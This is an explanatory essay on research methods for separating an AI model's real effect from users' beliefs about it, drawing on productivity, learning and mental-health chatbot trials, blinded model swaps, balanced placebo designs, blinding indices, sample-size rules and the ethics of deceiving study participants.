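Programmers may not notice how AI changes their work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 400 programmers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code, but they also deleted much more and switched between contexts more often. The study also surveyed 62 professionals who used AI, and most thought that their productivity had increased and little else had changed. These professionals may not have been among the programmers in the logs, so the study is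 only indirect evidence that programmers misjudge their own habits.

Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. Positive results were more common for perceived benefits than for objective ones, which fits METR's first trial. But perceived and objective measures often cover different things, such as satisfaction and speed, so a difference between them does not prove that anyone was mistaken.

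### Users who underestimated the benefit

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server, and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the control group's 161. Yet the Copilot users estimated that it had made them only 35% more productive.

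They underestimated it by more than these percentages suggest. A person who needs 55.8% less time can do about 2.3 times as much work per hour, which is a 126% rise in productivity. A 35% rise would have cut the time by only 26%.

After finishing the task without Copilot, the control group watched a one-minute demonstration video and estimated how much the tool would have helped them. Their average estimate was also 35%, the same as that of the group that had used Copilot for over an hour. This suggests that both groups were reporting a general impression of what such tools can do.

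Users in METR's first trial estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, and users in this trial estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%. These estimates are similar, although AI slowed users down in METR's trial and made them much faster in this one. People may roughly assume that AI helps a fair amount and report that regardless of its actual effect. Two trials with different tasks, tools and programmers are not enough to establish this, but they are evidence against correcting for bias by reducing every self-report by the same percentage.

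Using Copilot did change how much participants valued it. Peng and colleagues asked for the highest monthly price at which participants would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among people who had used it and $16.91 among those who had not. Perhaps users could tell that the tool was useful but could not express the benefit as a percentage.

The measured 55.8% is itself uncertain, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%, and the average leaves out people who did not finish. Participants also knew whether they had Copilot. The job advertisement had mentioned an "AI driven productivity tool", so some who did not get it may have been disappointed and worked less eagerly. But pay depended on speed, which gave both groups a strong reason to hurry, so low motivation is unlikely to explain most of a 90-minute difference.

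### Finishing a task and learning from it

Measuring speed can also miss a drawback that appears later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

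The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice.

In this trial, participants were right about the direction of AI's effect on their learning. The AI group found the tasks easier but reported learning less, and they scored lower on the quiz. How much they had learned may have been easier to judge than the question in METR's trial. Someone can check whether she understands a library by trying to remember how it works, without imagining what would have happened if she had worked differently.

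How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged only 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway.

Other research has found conflicting effects of AI on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead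 of hints.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after a stricter warning, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. When a control group secretly uses AI, the difference between the groups shrinks, so the study can miss a real benefit or harm.

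### Ranking measures by how easily belief changes them

We can roughly rank the six usual outcome measures by how easily belief changes them, starting with the most easily changed. The ranking is a judgment based on the asthma trial, the sham-AI experiments and the productivity studies, since no experiment has compared all six.

| Measure | What the user does | How belief can affect it |
|---|---|---|
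| Satisfaction | Rates the product | People may rate its reputation along with their experience |
| Self-rated benefit | Compares the result with an imagined one | Expectation supplies the missing comparison |
| Symptom scale | Describes recent feelings | Hope can improve mood, or only the answers |
| Time on a set task | Works until it is finished | People may try harder or check less |
| Quality, judged by blinded raters | Hands in work | People may put in more or less effort |
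| Later unaided performance | Does new work without AI | Earlier trust in the AI may have changed how much they practised |

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft programmers, cites a review in which researchers measured productivity mainly through satisfaction surveys, which are the easiest measures to influence. Satisfaction is worth knowing about, since people may reasonably prefer a tool that makes work more pleasant, but it is poor evidence that they get more done.

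Symptom scales rank below self-rated benefit because their questions are not about the AI. Researchers can use a depression questionnaire to ask the teacher how she has been sleeping and whether she enjoys things, then compare her answers with those of people who had no chatbot. If they ask her how much the chatbot helped, she has to judge for herself how she would have been without it. People who follow a chatbot's advice may say it helped, as many did in the British advice trial, even when their well-being is no better than that of people who chatted about hobbies.

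Timing a task avoids much of the bias in users' own estimates of how much AI helped, but a person can save time by doing worse work. Raters who don't know who used AI can judge the quality separately, although this blinding may fail if they recognise a model's style. They also need to look for the faults that matter, because a well-written answer can hide a mistake.

Later unaided performance is the measure that users' belief in the AI is least able to influence, because they take the test without it. But it measures only how well people do the task alone, and a tool can help without improving that, as a calculator does. Someone who will always have an assistant may not need to manage without one. Unaided performance matters more for students and for anyone who has to notice when the AI is wrong.

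Belief can affect all of these measures, because it can change effort, and effort changes real results. A programmer who is excited about a new tool may work harder for a week and finish her tasks in less time. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which programmers corrected code written by a language model. Those who knew where the code came from debugged it differently, performed differently and had a higher mental workload than those who did not.

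Similarly, in medicine, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found larger placebo effects when an observer's measurement depended on the patient's cooperation. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reports that placebos affected physical measurements but not biochemical ones. A patient's score on a strength test can depend on how hard she tries, whereas she can't change the level of a substance in her blood at will.

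An objective measure can therefore show that a result changed without showing that the model caused the change. Timing people's work in a productivity trial rules out imagined time savings, but not real savings that come from enthusiasm. Researchers need a matched sham to separate those savings from the model's contribution.

### When the feeling is the outcome

For distress, measures further down the ranking can capture the wrong thing. Asthma patients who feel better after a placebo still have narrowed airways, and delaying a drug that works could harm them. Wechsler and colleagues connect their result to social scientists' distinction between disease, what is wrong with the body, and illness, what the patient experiences. With low mood, the experience is most of the problem. If the teacher no longer feels miserable, no equivalent of the breathing test could show that she is as badly off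 as before.

Her report can still be inaccurate. She may want to please the researchers, or remember the past two weeks as better than they were because today is a good day. Depression also affects things other people can observe, such as whether she gets to work and sees her friends. If none of these improve, a better score is less convincing. But these observations only supplement what she says, because a teacher can be deeply unhappy and never miss a day of work.

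She can therefore judge well whether she feels better, but she is much worse at judging why. A researcher can take her mood reports seriously while giving little weight to her estimate of how much the chatbot improved her mood.

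## Study designs that could isolate the model's contribution

A chatbot that stayed silent or wrote nonsense would be a poor sham, because users would notice within a message or two. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help beginners with biology problems, did not blind its participants, explaining that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". But researchers can learn a lot without a placebo by giving every group a working system and varying only its description, the model behind it or a single feature.

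These designs estimate different parts of Y(m, b), where m stands for the presence of a model and b for the user's belief in it. If every group has a chatbot, m = 1 must mean the better version and m = 0 the worse one, and b = 1 must mean the user believes she has the better version.

### One system under two descriptions

When everyone gets the same output and only the label differs, m stays fixed, so any average difference between the groups is an effect of belief. If both groups get output from a good model, this effect is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). If both get output from a sham, it is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). The experiments with a fake AI in a computer mouse and with human labels on AI replies used this design.

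Such experiments cannot compare the effect of belief with the effect of the model. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* makes the same point about studies in which participants think they have had caffeine but none of them have. A study like this might find that belief adds 2 points, but it cannot show whether caffeine itself adds nothing or 20.

Participants also have to stay aware of the label. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes experiments that put true and false labels on relationship advice from humans and language models. In the second experiment, every page repeated who had supposedly written the advice, next to a small icon of a person or a robot.

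Staff who tell participants what to expect can also influence them through their behavior. *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps* (Gruszka, Burger and Jensen, 2019) points out that a clinician who tells a patient to expect relief may also become friendlier. It suggests letting an app choose the message at random and deliver it, so that no staff member knows which message each patient read. This is easy to do with AI products because the description is just text on a screen.

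### Different models behind one interface

In a blind model swap, researchers give two groups different models under the same name and interface. Both groups should then start with the same belief, so the difference in their outcomes estimates Y(1,b) − Y(0,b), the better model's advantage at that level of belief.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, compared two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches cognitive behaviour therapy. Both had the same character and exercises, but one used OpenAI language models to interpret and answer what people wrote, while the other followed fixed rules. For two weeks, 160 adults each used one version without knowing which they had.

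The language models did their narrow job better. Users confirmed the generative version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based one. But satisfaction was about the same (23.5 and 24.0 points), and both versions scored 3.9 for the bond users felt with the chatbot. A company that had compared its generative version only with a waiting list could easily have credited the language model with a bond that the rules-based version produced just as well.

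The trial was too small to rule out modest differences, and it measured how people felt about the app, not whether their mood improved. It ran in 2023 with models that are now very old, and filters checked every reply. Still, it shows that a scripted chatbot can serve as a believable control for two weeks. Participants today would probably recognise a script sooner, since many of them talk to a good assistant every day.

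An older or smaller model is harder to recognise than a script. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models, or no AI, on tasks from their own professions. All the models ran on the same custom-built website. Access to any model raised expert grades by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. Newer models did not lead to better grades, even though they produced better work on their own. Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it seems good enough.

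A swap therefore measures what a model adds when a particular group of people uses it, which may be much less than its lead on a benchmark. Merali's comparison between models isolates the model's contribution better than the comparison with no AI, because participants without AI knew they had none. But a swap between models is blind only if people cannot see or guess which model they have.

Giving models neutral names helps separate their contribution from users' expectations. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a picture-guessing game in which people played with models known only as the blue, yellow and orange robots. When the pictures were everyday photographs, players had no clear preference between models. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote on a huge scale, similarly hides the names of two models until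 the user has chosen the better answer. This removes most of the influence of reputation, but a vote for one answer does not show that either answer helped.

Hiding the model's name may not be enough to blind participants, because they can ask the chatbot what it is or recognise its speed and style. Researchers can instruct both models to give the same answer about their identity and can slow down the faster one. They should not remove every difference in style, though, because a clearer style may be part of what makes a model better.

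If one group must work without AI, researchers can avoid telling participants that other groups have it. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) reports an experiment in which 456 people rephrased a design problem, either by hand or in one of three ways with a language model. Participants did not know that other conditions existed, and the expert judges did not know which condition each result came from. Hiding the other conditions prevents the disappointment that may have affected the questionnaire group in the ChatMind trial. But the participants who used AI knew they were using it, so their beliefs about it remain a possible cause of any difference between groups.

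### Adding or removing one feature

A company often wants to know whether one part of its product, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, is worth keeping. It can give everyone the same chatbot and switch that part on for half of them. Like component studies of psychotherapy, this design measures only what that part contributes.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested two kinds of personalisation at Google DeepMind. On each of five consecutive days, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long survey about their lives for another, and neither for the rest. Everyone filled in the survey, even if their model had no access to it, so the groups did not differ in how much they had reflected on themselves beforehand.

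Repeated use changed people's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Without the non-personalised group, the researchers could have credited the memory feature with changes that five days of conversation would have produced anyway. Personalisation did somewhat affect how people shared information and took advice.

It is difficult to change only one feature of a model at a time. In the British advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the model had safety instructions, gave actionable advice and knew personal details, but the length of its replies also changed, and they were longest when the model combined these features. A feature can also change what people expect. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) compares five chatbots that help people set goals. Users' average rating of how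 much the chatbot would help their performance was 3.52 for a basic version and 3.81 for a version that made suggestions, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If users of the second version then reached more of their goals, either the suggestions or the higher expectations could explain it.

Researchers also need to know whether people used the feature. In Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues' survey of researchers who had run app trials, 41% thought it was harder than in other trials to determine which components participants had used. Conversation logs can help. If the chatbot never mentioned anything from an earlier session, its memory is very unlikely to have helped. The main analysis should still include everyone, because people who use a feature may differ from people who ignore it.

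Testing several features in one trial takes fewer participants than testing each separately. Luettgau and colleagues used all eight combinations of their three features, so each of the roughly 2,000 people who received personal advice counted toward all three comparisons. Three separate trials with the same precision would have needed about three times as many people in total.

### Crossing the model with its description

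None of the designs so far can show whether the model's effect depends on what people believe. The balanced placebo design can, because it tests every combination of what people get and what researchers tell them. An alcohol experiment that Alan Marlatt and colleagues published in 1973 made the design popular. At the time, most experts thought a drink triggered an automatic physical loss of control in alcoholics. Miller (1995), in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, describes how Marlatt's team disguised the taste of alcohol and divided both alcoholics and social drinkers into four groups. One group expected alcohol and got it, one expected it but didn't get it, one got it without knowing, and one neither expected nor got it.

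The participants thought they were rating the taste of different drinks, but the researchers were measuring how much they drank. The amount depended on whether participants believed the drinks contained alcohol, regardless of whether they did. Dozens of later experiments found that belief also influenced aggression, anxiety and sexual arousal, whereas poor performance on motor and memory tasks came mostly from the alcohol itself. Similarly, in the sham-AI experiments, belief affected what people reported more clearly than what they could do.

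With AI, the two "drinks" can be a strong and a weak model. In the following invented example, people work on a task and their scores improve by these numbers of points:

| | Told it is the strong model | Told it is the weak model | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Weak model | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Effect of the model | 3 | 4 | |

The strong model adds 3 points for people who think they have the strong model and 4 for people who think they have the weak one. Belief adds 2 points with the strong model and 3 with the weak one. The interaction is the difference between the model's two effects:

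interaction = (10 − 7) − (8 − 4) = −1

So the model and the belief together add one point less than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if hopeful users keep trying until the weak model gives them something useful, while the strong model usually gets it right the first time.

An open comparison, in which everyone knows which model they have, would show an advantage of 10 − 4 = 6 points. The better model accounts for only 3 or 4 of these points, depending on what people believe, but a buyer might attribute all 6 to it. A blind swap, in which users do not know which model they have, would probably give a figure between 3 and 4.

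These numbers measure only the strong model's advantage over the weak one, not how much either model helps compared with no AI. The 4 points in the bottom right of the table could come entirely from the weak model or entirely from practice. Researchers could add a fifth group without AI, but those participants would know this, so that comparison would again be unblinded.

### The balanced design with real models

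Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran an experiment very close to this. Each of 162 people used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. They first saw a page that introduced the model with a name, release year and capability scores. For two thirds of them, the page described a model from the same family that was stronger or weaker than the one they were about to use. All participants then made an image, wrote a message to a recruiter and invented funny meanings for sets of letters.

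Before they started, people who saw an exaggerated description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who saw an overly modest one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use, but the first group still had the higher opinion afterwards, even though most of them had used the weakest model in its family and most of the second group had used the strongest. This difference in models makes the result stronger evidence of the description's effect.

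The same imbalance weakens another finding. On the letter task, people who read the exaggerated description sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and copied more of the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description. But people with a weak model may need to ask again more often, regardless of what they have read about it. Comparing the groups' averages cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only people who used the same model.

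Morabito and colleagues did take the model into account when they analysed the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded. Each step up to a stronger model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step toward a more flattering description raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the description did not affect quality, but their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description could have had no effect or an effect nearly as large as that of a stronger model. The experiment is still good evidence that the model affects quality and that the description affects opinions.

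A balanced design also fails if people do not believe what they read, as happened when Kloft and colleagues described their fake AI as harmful. A group told that its model is weak might still expect quite a lot from it. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel (2011) warn in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* that sceptical participants may also wonder why they are being told what they have. To avoid this announcement, they propose telling everyone that they will get both the drug and the placebo, in random order, while secretly giving some people the same one twice. In a chatbot study, any difference between the two periods for those people could not be due to the model, but it could be due to practice. For people who use both models, what they learn from the strong one may carry over to the weak one.

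Some researchers leave out one of the four groups. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* reports an experiment that, for ethical reasons, had no group that drank alcohol without knowing it. The remaining three groups can still separate an effect of alcohol from an effect of belief. In the invented AI example, the same three groups would show that the model adds 3 points and belief adds 3. But without the omitted group's score of 8 in the table, researchers couldn't tell that the model adds 4 points for people with low expectations.

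### Measuring expectations and guesses

These designs all depend on what participants believe, so researchers should measure those beliefs. The Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire, a standard tool in psychotherapy research, has six questions on how logical the treatment seems, whether the person would recommend it to a friend and how much improvement they expect. Researchers can easily replace "treatment" with "assistant" and "symptoms" with the task in question.

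Researchers should ask participants what they expect from the system before they use it and again after their first contact with it. The first answers show whether the description set expectations as intended or, in a blind swap, whether the groups started with equal expectations. The second show whether using the model has revealed which one it is. In longer studies, researchers need to keep asking because expectations can fall for weeks, as they did among users of the Swiss placebo app.

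Participants can also guess which group they are in. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain several ways to summarise these guesses. The statistician Heejung Bang's index has a separate value for each group:

blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all participants in the group

People who answer "don't know" count only in the total. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers often accept values between −0.2 and 0.2, though this range is only a convention.

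*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* reports that of 139 women who had this fertility procedure, 89 guessed correctly that they had, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 did not know, so the index is (89 − 18) / 139 = 0.51. In the placebo group it was 0.23. Many women had apparently worked out what they received. In contrast, cardiologists in another trial could barely tell whether an AI or a human sonographer (ultrasound specialist) had made the assessments they reviewed. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate values of only 0.07 and 0.09 for that trial.

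The values for both groups need to be read together. In the Woebot trial, 66% of the people with the generative version guessed their group correctly, but only 34% of those with the rules-based version did. If everyone had to choose one or the other, the values are 0.32 and −0.32, and about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version. Their beliefs were therefore about equal, as a fair comparison requires, even though the values look like a failure of blinding in both groups.

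The benefit can also lead people to guess correctly. If the teacher feels much better after two weeks, she may conclude that she has the better chatbot. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* calls it unresolved whether treatments work because people see through the blinding, or people see through it because the treatments work. Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, had this difficulty with a trial of spinal manipulation. The treatment seemed much more effective among people who were not successfully blinded, but some in the placebo group may have based their guess on how they already felt.

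It helps to ask participants early which treatment they think they are getting, before the product has had much time to work. Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study*, related patients' guesses in week 6 of an antidepressant trial to their depression scores in week 12. Asking in week 6 is better than asking at the end, but patients who have already improved by then may both guess that they are on the drug and be better off in week 12. Researchers can also ask people why they guessed as they did. "It answered instantly" is a sign of poor blinding, but "I feel better" may not be.

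### Why adjusting for later expectations can mislead

If one group expects more than the other after the first session, correcting for this statistically by comparing people with equal expectations can introduce a new error. Suppose the strong model gives the teacher a useful answer on the first evening, and she becomes more hopeful, does the exercises it suggests and feels better. Her hope is part of how the model helped her, and the correction would remove the effect of that hope from the estimate.

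The correction also makes the groups less comparable. Someone who is as hopeful as the teacher after an evening with the weak model often has another reason for hope, such as a mood that was already lifting, and would probably do well with any chatbot. Comparing the teacher with people like this makes the strong model look less useful than it is.

When researchers estimate the model's effect, they can safely adjust for the expectations people reported before using it, because the model cannot have influenced them. To find out how much belief contributes, they should randomly assign descriptions of the model instead of relying on this adjustment. However, random assignment changes only the beliefs people start with, not the hope that a good conversation creates.

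### How many people a study needs

Blinding and good controls tend to make the measured difference smaller, and small differences need many participants, as Goldberg and colleagues note. For two equal groups, a common rule gives the number of people required in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The factor of 2 accounts for chance affecting the averages of both groups. Halving the effect quadruples the number of participants needed. With the more exact numerator of about 15.7, an effect of 0.8 requires about 25 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 requires about 393.

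A trial would need about 71 people per group to detect ChatMind's advantage of 0.47 over questionnaires alone, and more than 17,000 per group to detect its advantage of 0.03 over ChatGPT. The larger trial would not be worth running, because such a small advantage would hardly matter. A better approach is to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, such as the rough figure of 0.24 for depression.

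Real studies need more participants than the rule gives. If 37% of participants drop out, as in one version of the ChatMind figures, researchers must recruit about 624 people per group to finish with 393, and the dropouts may still bias the result. Akbulut and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. A simple calculation gives about 234 people per group, but they aimed for 380, partly because they used a stricter threshold to allow for testing many outcomes.

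Detecting an interaction takes the most participants. Suppose scores in the invented 2×2 example have a standard deviation of 10 points. An experiment could detect the model's average effect of 3.5 points with about 260 people in total, but it would need about 12,600 to detect the interaction of 1 point. The interaction needs more people because it is smaller and because chance has more effect on a difference between two differences. Most balanced experiments will therefore give useful estimates of the model's effect and of belief's effect, but only an imprecise estimate of how the two combine.

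### Consent and deception

In an ordinary placebo trial, researchers withhold information but do not lie, because participants know they may get either treatment. In a balanced placebo design, researchers lie to two of the four groups. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) knew of no study that had used this design with patients, and suspected ethical worries were the reason.

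The American Psychological Association allows deception only if a study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress, and they must explain the deception by the end of data collection. Miller and colleagues think these rules are not enough, because people still cannot decide in advance whether they are willing to be deceived. They recommend "authorized deception", in which researchers state on the consent form that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and promise an explanation at the end.

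Limited evidence favours giving such a warning, despite the worry that it will make everyone suspicious. In one experiment with 68 psychology students, a warning that they might be misinformed did not change how they assigned responsibility in a rape case, though Miller and colleagues admit that psychology students may expect deception anyway. Enck and colleagues cite a later experiment on pain in which authorised deception did not distort the results either.

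Morabito and colleagues told participants in the consent form that they would be using a language model, and revealed the false descriptions at the end. This seems acceptable when the task is inventing funny acronyms. Presenting a weak model as a strong one would be much riskier with health advice, because participants might trust a bad answer they would otherwise have checked, and could act on it before the deception is explained.

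For a mental health chatbot, a blind swap is usually the better choice. Researchers can honestly tell people that they will get one of two versions and find out which afterwards. They lose the separate estimate of belief's effect but still learn whether the better model helps. The balanced design is better suited to low-stakes tasks, where a false description can do little harm. In either case, researchers should tell participants the truth before they rely on the product in their own lives.

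### Matching the design to the question

Researchers can often blind the people who measure the outcome even when participants know which treatment they received. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting trials, recommends considering this whenever researchers cannot blind participants. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* describes a planned trial in which either a ChatGPT-based chatbot or a clinician explains to patients how to prepare for a colonoscopy. The patients will know which one they spoke to, but the doctors who score how clean the bowel is will not.

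The follow-up times in the table are suggestions based on the trials in earlier sections.

| Question | Control | Main outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does belief in the AI change results? | The same system with a different description | Performance, with ratings reported separately | End of the session, and again after several weeks of use |
| Does a better model improve people's work? | A weaker model with the same name and interface | Quality, judged by blinded raters, and time | End of each task |
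| Does a language model help mood more than a script? | A scripted chatbot with the same exercises | A symptom scale that does not mention the chatbot | End of treatment and three months later |
| Is one feature worth having? | The same chatbot without it | Whatever the feature is meant to improve | After enough sessions for people to have used it |
| Do the model and belief depend on each other? | All four combinations of model and description | Performance on a low-stakes task | End of the session, before the explanation |
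| Do people learn from working with the AI? | The same practice without AI | A test without AI | Several weeks later |
| Should someone adopt the product? | Whatever people would otherwise use, compared openly | The result that matters to the user, with blinded assessors if possible | As long as people are likely to use it |
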